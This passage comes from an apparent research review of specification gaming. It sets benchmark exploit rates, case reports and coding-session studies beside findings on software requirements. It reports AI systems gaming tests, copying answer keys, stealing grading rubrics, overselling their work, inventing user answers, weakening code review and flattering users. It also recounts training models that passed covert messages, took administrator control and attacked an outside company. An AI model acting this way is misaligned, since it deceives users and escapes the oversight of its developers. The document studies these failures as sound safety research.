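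### Rates from longer tasks and newer models

*SWE-Marathon* (2026) gave agents very long software projects with no deliberately impossible tests. In 13.8% of 1,300 runs, the agent appeared to try to exploit the check, and in 10.2% the finished work contained a clear way around it. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 of these workarounds, so none earned a reward. Among the models with 200 runs each, the share of runs with a clear workaround ranged from 26.0% for GPT-5.5 to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, the reverse of their order in the copying study. These counts include only exploits the auditors recognised.

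*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on evaluating language models, warns against pooling exploit rates, and two results for closely related models show why. In one benchmark that the survey cites, the exploit rate rose 23-fold, from 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 to 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version with added reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1, another model built from it, and found a rise of 56%. Both studies suggest that reinforcement learning encourages gaming, but the size of the effect depends on how many shortcuts the tasks offer and how much skill it takes to use them.

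The latest models may game benchmarks less than earlier ones. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that rates of confirmed violations on five agent benchmarks generally rose from one release to the next, then fell with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The largest drops were on SWE-Bench Pro. The comparison did not equalise the agents' access to the internet or to a project's past versions, which sometimes contain the answer to a task, so differences in access could explain some of the change between releases.

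## Case reports and observation of AI systems in use

AI systems also game specifications outside tests designed to elicit this behavior. The oldest evidence comes from researchers who were training a system for a task and recorded what it did instead.

### Collections of cases

Krakovna and colleagues gathered many such accounts in 2020. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) retells one about a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball. The claw hovered in front of the ball instead, and the person judging it thought it had succeeded.

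Dharna and colleagues published a newer collection of 26 cases, 16 of which the researchers involved had not documented before. The collection mostly leaves out staged tests, such as tests of whether a model will resort to blackmail, and focuses on surprises that arose in work with other aims. Some of the surprises were welcome, such as a famous winning move in the board game Go.

In one case, a programmer wanted an AI system to explore the world of the video game *Pokémon Red*, so he rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before. It soon found its way outdoors, but then stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water and flowers and people walking about kept producing new screens. He fixed this by requiring a bigger difference before a screen counted as new.

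In another case, a model turned aerial photographs into maps and then back into photographs. Training rewarded it if the final photograph matched the original. A simple map leaves out much of the detail in a photograph, so the model hid that detail in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see. For example, black dots on a white roof reappeared in the final photograph although the map looked plain grey there.

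A third group of researchers trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with no edge, and the hiders learned to run away forever. The researchers added walls and a penalty for leaving the area. The agents then found bugs in the simulated physics, including one that let seekers "surf" on top of boxes.

Such cases show what sort of requirement designers forget and how they discover the omission. The Pokémon player's score rose the whole time, and its designer found the problem only by looking at where the player was standing in the game.

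Case reports do not show how often AI systems game their objectives, because nobody counted the training runs that went as planned. Researchers also have more reason to write up a funny failure than a dull one, and they cannot write up one they never noticed. Dharna and colleagues say that most experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions. This is an informed opinion about how common loopholes are, but it does not establish how often systems find them.

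*Your AIs don't do what you want, this is really bad* draws on a larger collection of more than three thousand examples of reward hacking, but these are also only the ones that somebody found. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *MALT* (2025), a set of 10,919 labelled records of agents at work. It includes behaviour that researchers prompted the agents to show, because its purpose is to test whether monitoring systems can recognise such behaviour. The share of records that contain gaming therefore does not measure how often agents game tasks unprompted.

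### Gaming in ordinary tests of ability

METR also sees gaming when it is only measuring what a model can do. In one of its tasks, a model must speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model while keeping the final weights, the numbers that training produces, the same. The scoring program measures the time taken and compares the weights with a reference copy, so a model can skip the training and copy the reference weights. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* reports that METR found a gaming rate of almost 100% on this task, but its author chose the task because it was the easiest to game.

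The requirement that the script train something is implicit. Nobody would want a fast script that works only when the answer is already on the disk.

In 2025, METR also tested whether extra instructions would help. Rogero reproduces the results.

| Instruction added to the task | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| To stick to approaches the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
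| Not to cheat | 80% |
| Not to reward hack | 70% |
| To take no shortcuts, because Alzheimer's researchers will use the script | 70% |

Every percentage is a multiple of five, so there may have been as few as 20 runs per instruction. With 20 runs, the difference between 80% and 95% is three runs, which could easily be chance. The table is therefore poor evidence that appealing to the designer's intentions increases gaming, but better evidence that general appeals do not solve the problem, since gaming remained common with all of them.

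Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had more success when they prohibited one specific shortcut. "Do not cheat" leaves the model to decide what counts as cheating. A model that copies the reference weights after reading this instruction may think the method is legitimate, or it may know it is cheating and do it anyway, and the percentages don't show which.

Tests with accidental faults link specification gaps to gaming more directly. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports nine ambiguous programming problems in its benchmark, for which a program could follow the description and still fail the tests. In some, the expected answer followed an obvious rule, such as coming first alphabetically, but in others the choice was arbitrary. Models gamed the tests much more often on the ambiguous problems than on the others. Nine problems is a small sample, and some of these tests are nearly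 impossible to pass honestly, so the result may be better evidence about impossible tasks than about omissions in general.

METR has continued to find gaming in newer models. According to Rogero, METR's report for February and March 2026 describes Claude Opus 4.6 attempting, successfully or not, to game about 80% of its runs on an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. The model tried various ways of stealing the grading rubric from the testing software.

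In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated on its main set of software tasks. On one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR did not consider the results a robust measure of what the model could do.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete hard tasks or appear to have completed them. METR based this on public documents, incidents that AI companies had disclosed to it privately, and cheating in its own tests. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

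These findings apply mainly to difficult, automatically scored tasks. *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them* similarly reports that models exploit realistic problems in GSO, a benchmark for making code faster, even though nobody made those problems impossible. But a model has less to gain from a shortcut when it can do the job properly, and most users do not give it a hidden answer key to look for. An 80% rate on MirrorCode is therefore weak evidence of how often the same model games everyday requests.

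### What developers report about their own models

In its own tests, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6, while searching the web for answers to test questions, sometimes identified the benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key. Rogero reports two successful attempts and 16 failed ones. The rate of such attempts can't be calculated without the number of runs in which the model simply answered the question.

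Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had a model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-Bench Pro. The reviewing model judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Looking up an existing fix is good practice in most programming jobs. It is a problem on a benchmark because the designers want to know whether the model can solve the task itself, and a user with a new problem will have no existing fix for the model to find.

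The most serious case occurred at OpenAI in 2026, when models in training exploited a flaw in an internal system for managing software to pass messages to each other. They later gained administrator control. This went on for more than two months, until the activity crashed the system in early July. OpenAI removed the models' access, fixed the flaws and continued the training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. They then got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given.

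OpenAI learned of the first exploit because it broke something. If the models had been more careful with the system, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover the exploit. Software defect records are also biased towards failures that cause visible trouble.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The account is detailed enough to follow the failure from the training signal to the update's withdrawal.

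The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are a reasonable proxy for helpfulness, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people can like an answer that is bad for them. Someone who asks whether to resign tomorrow may give an enthusiastic yes a thumbs-up and regret resigning a month later. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

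OpenAI already had some protection against sycophancy. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI therefore knew about the requirement, but the checks it used to decide whether to release the update did not cover it.

According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI told its testers to concentrate on tone and style and gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some testers still said the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which some users receive the new version and others keep the old one. Users rated the new version well, which persuaded OpenAI to release it.

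Checking for flattery was an implicit requirement, which OpenAI would presumably have confirmed at once if a tester had asked. The testers' unease was closer to tacit knowledge. They could tell that something was wrong, much as the experienced employee at the support desk can hear that a customer has given up. But a sense that the model is "off" is hard to weigh against a favourable percentage. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's name for this kind of testing, "vibe checks", which are meant to catch what automatic evaluations and A/B tests miss. The vibe checks did catch a problem in this case, but OpenAI went with the A/B test results.

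Those tests were a weak check on this reward because they also relied on users' reactions, so an answer that wins a thumbs-up by flattering the user is likely to do well in the tests too. A second measurement is most useful when an answer that does well on the first can still do badly on the second.

Users complained about the flattery, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it. OpenAI acted quickly largely because the change was obvious and ChatGPT has many users. A slight increase in flattery, or one that affected only a few conversations, would have produced fewer complaints and might have stayed in place.

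The contribution of the thumbs-up signal is less certain, because the update also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment, which Willison quotes, was that each change had looked beneficial individually but that together they may have caused the shift in the model's behaviour. OpenAI made this assessment after the event, and it does not separate the effects of the individual changes.

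Rogero recounts a 2026 case in which OpenAI trained a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so ChatGPT learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of its answers to train new models, and several versions ended up mentioning goblins too often. Nobody had thought to specify that a nerdy assistant should mention goblins only occasionally.

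### What goes wrong in real coding sessions

Records of programmers working with coding agents come closer to showing how often things go wrong in ordinary use. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. A language model searched the sessions for episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done, and a second pass removed those without enough evidence. This left 16,118 episodes, or about 13 per 100 developer messages in code editors and 5 per 100 at the command line. An episode could belong to more than one type in the table.

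| What the agent did | Share of the 16,118 episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke a rule the developer had stated | 38% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 23% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 12% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10% |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 3% |

In 44% of the episodes where the agent misread the developer, the instruction was ambiguous or left out something important. One developer asked for pagination and wanted separate pages to click through, but the agent built a page that loaded more items as the user scrolled. Incomplete or unclear instructions were a cause in 15% of all episodes.

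Specification gaps explain only a minority of the failures that developers objected to. More often, the developer had stated the requirement and the agent ignored it. The comparison is biased, however, because people are more likely to notice when an agent breaks a rule they have just written than when it ignores something they never thought to mention. Causes were also hard to determine. The language model could not identify one in 27% of episodes, and its labels matched the experts' labels 72% of the time in a sample that experts had labelled.

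The study counts only problems that developers noticed and raised in the conversation, so it misses mistakes they corrected without comment or never saw. From February 2025 to April 2026, episodes became rarer per message, but broken rules and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. Inaccurate reports can also hide other failures, so the decline may partly reflect agents getting better at appearing to have finished.

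Most of these episodes are not specification gaming. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) looked for behaviour closer to it in 8,600 sessions from the company's own work and from SWE-chat, a public collection that Tang and colleagues also used. A language model read each session and flagged two kinds of behaviour. In *overselling*, the agent describes its work more favourably than the evidence in the session supports. In *monitor evasion*, the agent weakens a test or review without permission. A second model then argued against every case the first had called severe.

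Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. In one session, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a plan and record the answers. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty replies. The agent invented an answer each time, saved the answers as the user's decisions and presented a summary. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

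The 1.9% depends heavily on who was in the sample. A single user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules about code review. Many sessions had no review process to evade, so the rate among sessions in which evasion was possible must be higher than 1.9%. Some users seemed not to mind evasion. One agent repeatedly merged its changes past the project's safeguards, and the user just asked it to add more.

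### A company that doubled its output

Studies of conversations can only find problems that show up in the conversation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks at what happened to the finished code. It covers 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) submitted by 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026.

In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, compared with 21.2 in early 2025. He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The rest came from changes that affected everyone at once, which AI may or may not have caused.

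The target was an easily gamed proxy, since a developer can split one change into several. He and his colleagues found little sign of such splitting. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and output rose when each developer started using AI, while announcing the target had little effect. In this case, a large group of people and AI tools worked towards an incomplete measure without gaming it in the most obvious way, although the researchers note that they did not measure the value of the extra code.

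To look for a fall in quality, they counted *reverts*, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company and did not rise when a developer started using AI. If AI tools had suddenly begun to violate many requirements that people cared about, more work would probably have been undone, so this is evidence against a sharp drop in quality.

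However, the number of reverts per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times its earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. A developer who used to submit 100 pull requests, two of them reverts, would now submit 180, with 2.8 reverts. The share of reverts would fall from 2% to about 1.6%, but there would be more mistakes to undo. Bug fixes grew faster than output as a whole, to 2.6 times their earlier level. He and colleagues could not tell whether the bugs were old ones that developers finally had time to fix or new ones in code written by AI. Within two weeks of an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, but this is a rough test.

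A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is better than repairing it. Reverts are therefore good evidence of a missing requirement when new code immediately breaks a checkout page, but they reveal very little about a change that makes the program slightly harder to maintain, or about a support agent that closes tickets too early while the manager's metrics look good. Developers also discard much of agents' work before it can be reverted. Tang and colleagues cite a study of SWE-chat in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote survived into the final version.

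People have to read code to notice problems in it, and at this company they read less of it. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automatic reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. A constant share of reverts could therefore mean that the code was as good as before, or that it was somewhat worse and people were less likely to notice.

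*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code have fallen by roughly half since early 2024, both for changes with signs of AI use and for those without. Humans reviewed about 80% of the changes without such signs, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with them. He et al. found no such difference at their company when they compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same developer in the same month, and the AI-written ones drew slightly more comments. Reviewers there do not seem to have treated AI's work more leniently; each just had about twice as many pull requests to review.

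## What the requirements findings predict about how often gaming occurs

Knowing how often specifications omit requirements is not enough to predict how often AI systems game those specifications. Many omissions do no harm, because the system does the right thing anyway or gains nothing by doing the wrong thing.

### Four conditions for gaming

An unstated requirement leads to gaming only if four things are true:

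1. The specification omits the requirement.
2. The system does not meet it by default.
3. Violating it raises the score.
4. The system finds this way of raising its score and uses it.

All four held at the support desk. Since gaming needs all of them, the chance that a system games one particular requirement is a product of four rates, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

$$P(\text{omitted}) \times P(\text{unmet}\mid\text{omitted}) \times P(\text{pays}\mid\text{omitted, unmet}) \times P(\text{taken}\mid\text{omitted, unmet, pays})$$

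The conditional probabilities matter because the model and the test writer may overlook the same requirements. Suppose a task has ten unstated requirements, a model misses six of them by default, and the tests leave two unchecked. If the test writer overlooked those two at random, an average of 1.2 requirements are both missed and unchecked. If the test writer overlooked the same unusual cases as the model, the number rises to 2. Analysts' interview reports tended to omit the same elements, which suggests that such overlap is common.

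The formula also treats a requirement that the system meets by default as safe. An agent that normally solves problems may stop doing so if training rewards it for closing unsolved tickets, and in that case the product underestimates how often gaming occurs.

### Which rates anyone has measured

Researchers in both fields have measured omissions. Analysts' reports contained 42% and 35% of what a client knew, and in 56% of sessions with coding agents the first instruction lacked something that later proved necessary. Reward functions seem no more complete. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight simple checks for common errors, applied them to published reward functions for self-driving cars, and found flaws in nearly all of them. Not every flaw is an omission, but it seems safe to assume that a specification of any size omits something.

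Software research has much less evidence on whether builders meet requirements that were left unstated. The Turkish engineers filled about 86% of the gaps silently, but nobody checked whether they had guessed right. Yang and colleagues measured this directly for AI and found that models reliably met 41% of unstated requirements. *The Specification Paradox* is therefore too strong, at least for common conventions, in stating that language models do not infer an organisation's implicit objectives.

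Whether a violation is rewarded depends on the check. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a model to cheat on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified by writing a patch that passed the tests without solving the problem. The model saw the tests and the start of the developers' own fix. Rajan then ran each passing patch beside the developers' fix to compare their behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a patch that passed but behaved differently for 22% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 58%. The difference affected a case mentioned in the task description for only 8% of the tasks with Sonnet 4 and 22% with Sonnet 5.5.

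A test that accepts a wrong patch does not necessarily favor it over a correct one, since both would pass. Cheating may not save effort either, because when a fault is small, the shortest patch that passes is often the right one. When Rajan hid the developers' fix from Claude Sonnet 5.5, 31% of the model's successful "exploits" were the correct fix.

Only AI studies have measured how often a system takes an opportunity to game its objective, and few of them isolate that rate. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model o3 gamed 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. Some of those tasks may have had no exploitable flaw, so the 0.7% combines the chance that a task had a flaw with the chance that o3 would exploit it. *ImpossibleBench* isolates the latter because a program can pass its tests only by violating a requirement, but that requirement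 is stated rather than tacit.

Nobody has measured all four rates on the same tasks, so multiplying Yang's figure for travel advice by Rajan's for Python programs would give a number that applies to neither task.

The closest thing to a combined rate comes from training data. Researchers had trained a coding model on recordings of agents at work, keeping only those in which the agent's patch passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 patches that differed from the known correct fix, and 19.4% gave a different answer from that fix on a case mentioned in the task description. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a different order or format, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes. Further model reviews put the figure between 6.4% and 10.5%, and a second set of training data gave 5.4%. No person labelled any of the cases.

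That 6.9% mostly reflects gaps in the tests, since the descriptions mentioned the cases that went wrong. It also mixes gaming with mistakes. One patch recognised the random numbers the tests used and returned prepared answers, which is hard to do by accident. Another loaded only 400 of 589 components, which could easily be an oversight.

Models often don't cheat even when they could. On DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, Rajan found that a model could cheat on 9 of 112 tasks (8%) in a single attempt. A model that reviewed 1,344 passing patches from DeepSWE's public leaderboard judged 12 (0.9%) to be wrong.

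### An estimate for 1,000 tasks

Suppose that every task a company gives an agent has ten unstated requirements, and that the agent reliably meets four of them, in line with Yang's result. The other six are open. No study shows how often the agent would game at least one of the six, so the calculation has to assume a rate per task, *q*. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one case in 1,000 tasks is

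$$1-(1-q)^{1000}$$

| Assumed rate per task (*q*) | Expected cases in 1,000 tasks | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1% | 10 | over 99.9% |

The ten requirements, the rates and the independence are all assumptions. Only the four-in-ten figure comes from an experiment, which covered just three kinds of writing task.

Even a careful agent could game 1% of tasks, because with six open requirements per task it would only have to game each one about once in 600 tasks. If violating an open requirement benefited the agent 5% of the time, it would have to take one such opportunity in 30 to reach a rate of 1%, or one in 300 to reach 0.1%. METR's 0.7% and the 0.9% of wrong patches on DeepSWE both lie between these two assumed rates, although those figures come from difficult tasks with automatic scoring, and the DeepSWE figure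 includes honest mistakes.

Better elicitation would have a limited effect on gaming. If it halved the number of open requirements, it would also roughly halve *q*. If *q* started at 0.1%, the chance of at least one case would fall from 63% to 39%. If *q* started at 1%, the chance would fall only to 99.3%, though the company could expect five cases instead of ten. An error in the four-in-ten figure would matter even less, because an agent that met none of the ten requirements by default would have a rate less than twice as high. Published gaming rates vary far more, from under 1% to almost 100%. The estimate therefore depends mainly on the agent's behaviour, which the software studies did not measure.

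Independence is the least realistic assumption, because copies of one model share its tendencies and agents copy cheats from each other. Suppose the 1,000 tasks fall into ten groups of 100, and agents game either every task in a group or none. With the same average rate of 0.1%, the chance of any gaming falls from 63% to 1%, but any gaming that does occur affects at least 100 tasks.

### Gaps that survive careful work

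Research on software requirements suggests that some gaps in AI objectives will remain even after careful elicitation. It also suggests that these gaps will cluster where features interact and in rare conditions, and that people will find them late. It cannot be used to estimate how often gaming occurs.

Some gaps survive careful work. The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the new version, and a model cheated on 23 of them in a single attempt. METR had tried its tasks on people and AI agents to make the tasks robust to cheating, but o3 still found ways around the scoring.

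The same pattern appears when an AI elicits requirements. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) describes OntoAgent, an AI interviewer that works from an ontology, a structured description of the topics to ask about. OntoAgent found 74% of the unstated requirements about how users interact with a system, 64% of those about content and 55% of those about style. An ordinary language model found less than 1% of the style requirements, so a structured guide to the subject makes a large difference. But OntoAgent still missed 26% to 45% of each kind, even though the researchers had listed all the answers beforehand.

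This prediction was easy to get right, since only a perfect record would refute it. Some checks also seem to resist gaming. A team of AI attackers could not cheat on any of 61 tasks in a benchmark of scientific work, although Rajan used another method and found some looseness in the benchmark's scoring.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the stronger claim that better engineering would not close the gaps in a specification of human values. It argues that how people behave does not settle what they ought to want, that human values conflict and cannot be compared on a common scale, and that any written specification will fit badly in the new situations that advanced AI creates. The last argument resembles the idea of emergent requirements. The surviving gaps are consistent with the paper's claim, but they are equally consistent with good checks being possible and requiring a lot of resources.

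### Where the gaps lie

The evidence on feature interactions is mixed. In *SpecBench*, the largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points for tasks with a reference solution under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks with one over 25,000 lines. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the connections between parts of a program multiply much faster than the tests of single features. This fits what Lutz and Mikulski found on spacecraft. However, the hidden tests mostly combined features by design, so they could not show whether gaps are more common where features interact than elsewhere.

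The prediction about rare conditions has somewhat better support. Yang's models were much less likely to meet unstated requirements that apply only in particular situations. Some of the wrong fixes in Rajan's training data also involve special cases. For example, one set a cookie for every subdomain of a website even when the setting that should prevent this was on.

The most striking cases of gaming do not fit the requirements findings at all. In one of METR's examples, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program searched the scoring software for the answer the software had already calculated, returned that answer, and interfered with the timing. This violated the central requirement of the task, that the program do the calculation, and human analysts rarely miss a requirement that central.

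One could also call this flaw a feature interaction within the test equipment, because the submitted program could reach into the scoring program. A designer who looked for gaps only in the product's rarer functions would not have found it.

### When gaming appears

Missing software requirements were often discovered late, in integration tests, in vehicle tests or in flight. People have also discovered gaming late. OpenAI, for example, took more than two months to notice its models' secret message system.

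Gaming that is discovered late may have begun early. In most runs of one METR task, o3 described a plan to game the task in its first response. A model can game a new task immediately if it has already learned such habits in training. In *SpecBench*, by contrast, the gap for two of the three coding agents started small and grew in later rounds of revision, as one would expect if an agent first does the easy honest work and then looks for other ways to gain points.

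A team testing an agent might watch the first hundred tasks less closely than the next thousand if it expected gaming to develop gradually, even though a model like o3 would have shown the problem on the first day.

### What software studies did not predict

Requirements research gives no reason to expect that practice at mathematics and programming would make a builder more likely to exploit an unrelated check. But reinforcement learning, mostly on such problems, raised gaming in all four pairs of models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared. Averaged across the pairs, gaming rose in seven of the eight settings. The trained models also wrote more often about how a check worked, noting for instance that they could score well on a data-entry task without knowing what the task was. The researchers could not tell whether the models thought about checks more or only put those thoughts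 into words more often.

A model's ability affects two of the four rates in opposite directions. Stronger models guess more of what people leave unsaid. OpenAI's o3-mini reliably met 44.7% of unstated requirements, about a fifth more than Llama 3.3. But stronger models also find more ways to cheat a check. Between two versions of Claude Sonnet, the share of tasks where the model could do so rose from 22% to 58%. A more capable model could therefore game its specifications more or less often than an older one, depending on which effect is larger. Rajan recommends always naming the attacking model when reporting the share of tasks it could cheat on, because that share depends on both the tests and the model.

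Gaming may also depend on what the system can see. o3 gamed tasks more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, as on HCAST. METR suggests that this may be because the model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. However, the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and o3 used different supporting software on them.

### Whether AI failures are requirements problems

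Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019) argue for the comparison directly in *Superintelligence Safety*. They treat King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold as a badly specified requirement, and say that to their knowledge nobody had yet described AI safety as a requirements problem. They think formal logic could remove much of the ambiguity from such a wish, but that requirements engineering has no general solution for incompleteness.

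Kaindl and Ferdigg also identify where the comparison fails. The established theory includes the goals of the people who want a system but not goals of the system itself, because ordinary software has none that matter. An advanced AI system might form new goals while running, so they call for an extended theory that covers both kinds of goal and how to keep them aligned. Without one, requirements theory can describe the omission of a requirement but not the system's choice to exploit it.

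Yoav Hollander, whose company tests self-driving vehicles, uses the term "spec bugs" for stated requirements that fail to capture what people want (Hollander, 2025, *Spec bugs*). In his example, a stationary delivery robot blocked a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement. Probably nobody had thought that a robot doing nothing could be unsafe. He argues that such bugs are obvious once found but that nobody can list them all beforehand, and that the simpler kinds of reward hacking are similar. He claims that developers could mostly eliminate these simpler kinds, but not deliberate deception, by repeatedly looking for bad shortcuts and penalising them in training.

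The opposing view is that experience with ordinary software misleads people about AI. *AI Is Not Software* argues that developers "grow" a model's behaviour from data rather than writing it. *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* adds that a bug in ordinary software stays fixed, whereas a retrained model may misbehave again on a prompt that nobody tested. If so, adding a missing requirement to the specification is less certain to work for an AI system. That weakens Hollander's claim about repeated bug-finding, but not his point about why the requirement was missing.

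In the discussion of *AI Is Not Software*, one reader objects that engineers already build reliable systems from unreliable parts. They measure how often each part fails and add backups, such as a second steering motor in a car. This works well if the parts fail independently. But two models trained on similar data and tests may fail in the same way, which would make the second a poor backup for the first.

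*Why Software Requirements Get Easier in an AI Economy* questions whether past omission rates will continue. It predicts that most new requirements will eventually come from other programs, and that these should be easier to gather than requirements from people. This shift may happen where AI systems deal only with each other, but it would not help the support desk, whose customers are people.

### Models that know the missing requirement

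All the software studies concern knowledge that fails to reach the builder, but many AI systems that game a check already have that knowledge. METR showed o3 its own plan to copy the answer from the scoring software and asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" all 10 times. On some other tasks it reliably maintained that its shortcuts were what the user wanted, so it wasn't simply agreeing with a leading question.

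One older AI system circled endlessly in a boat-racing game, collecting points instead of finishing the race. It had no general knowledge of what a race was, so it had no basis for recognizing the behavior as wrong. A modern language model, by contrast, could tell the support desk's manager that customers want their problems solved, and then close the tickets anyway. Interviewing her to extract this requirement would give the model no new information.

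Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* distinguishes specifying what people value from making an AI system care about it. Some researchers had expected both to be hard. Barnett argues that specifying has turned out easier than they expected, because GPT-4 can judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person and can state its judgements when asked. The researchers he criticises, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reply that understanding was never the main difficulty and that the hard part is getting a system to act on it. METR's results with o3 support both sides, since the model could judge its plan correctly but this did not stop it from making the plan.

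In *When is misalignment just a bug*, Hollander lists six kinds of failure, from a system that never learned that something was wrong to one that deceives its developers over long periods. He then compares them with Anthropic's report on its model Fable 5. The simplest kinds, which most resemble missing requirements, did not clearly appear in the report. Cases in which the model knew that an action was unwanted and took it anyway were more prominent. One coding agent found a finished solution in the project's history, recognised that someone was grading the task, used the solution and did not mention it in its report. Hollander notes that developers may remove the simple failures before they publish, so Anthropic's report does not show how common those failures are in training.

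The best reply is that someone still has to write the tests. Daniel Berry's *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) counts the measures used to evaluate an AI system, and the values those measures must reach, as part of its requirements specification. On that view, a gap in the tests is a gap in the specification, even if the agent knows what is missing. Whoever writes the tests has the same difficulty as any client in thinking of everything that matters.

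The difficulty remains even when a model that knows what people want writes the tests. When Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block known exploits, 62% of the tests rejected the correct fix. In another step, a model judged whether the new tests worked. It counted seven tasks as repaired, but only one was. Knowing a requirement is different from writing a test that accepts all good work and rejects all bad work, much as the Madrid analysts understood more about the recycling plant than they put in their reports.

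The reply explains why checks have holes, so the software findings are still useful for deciding where to look, but it does not explain why a system that recognises a hole uses it. The people who tried METR's tasks could have used the same holes and were paid more for higher scores, yet METR knows of only one who gamed a task in the way the models did. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did so. Still, their record would have predicted o3's behaviour very poorly, because o3 gamed one of the tasks in every run that METR recorded.

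## How missing requirements and specification gaming are caught

Ordinary testing is badly suited to finding a requirement that nobody wrote down. Eight to Late's *The case of the missed requirement* quotes an explanation from Robert Glass, a software engineer. Engineers write test cases to verify that a program meets each of its requirements, so nobody writes a test for a requirement that is missing from the specification. Reviewers who compare the program with the specification have no reason to look for it either.

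In an earlier study, *Persistent Software Errors*, Glass (1981) examined errors that had escaped testing, taking 100 recent ones from each of two software systems already in use on military aircraft. He put 60 of the 200 under "omitted logic", meaning that the code lacked something it needed, such as a condition. Only 11 involved inadequate requirements. These numbers support his later argument less well than they seem to, because code can lack a condition that the requirements clearly state, and a test written from the requirements could catch that. However, the 11 is probably too low, because Glass set aside reports that asked for a change instead of describing an error, and a user who discovers a missing requirement may well file a change request.

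Berry (2021), in *Distribution of Requirements Defects*, found a far higher share in one company's plan-driven projects, where 61 of 66 defects (92%) came from missing requirements. In 51 of those 61 cases, an existing feature could not work without the missing requirement. Berry would count a missing check for division by zero as a missing requirement, while Glass would probably have called it omitted logic, so the gap between 5.5% and 92% is partly due to how defects were labeled.

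Automatic scores have the same weakness as tests. The manager of the support desk could write a thousand tests from her instruction, each checking that the number of open tickets falls, and an agent that closes every ticket without reading it would pass them all. She needs information that the instruction doesn't contain, and she could start by asking her colleagues.

### Estimating what reviewers have missed

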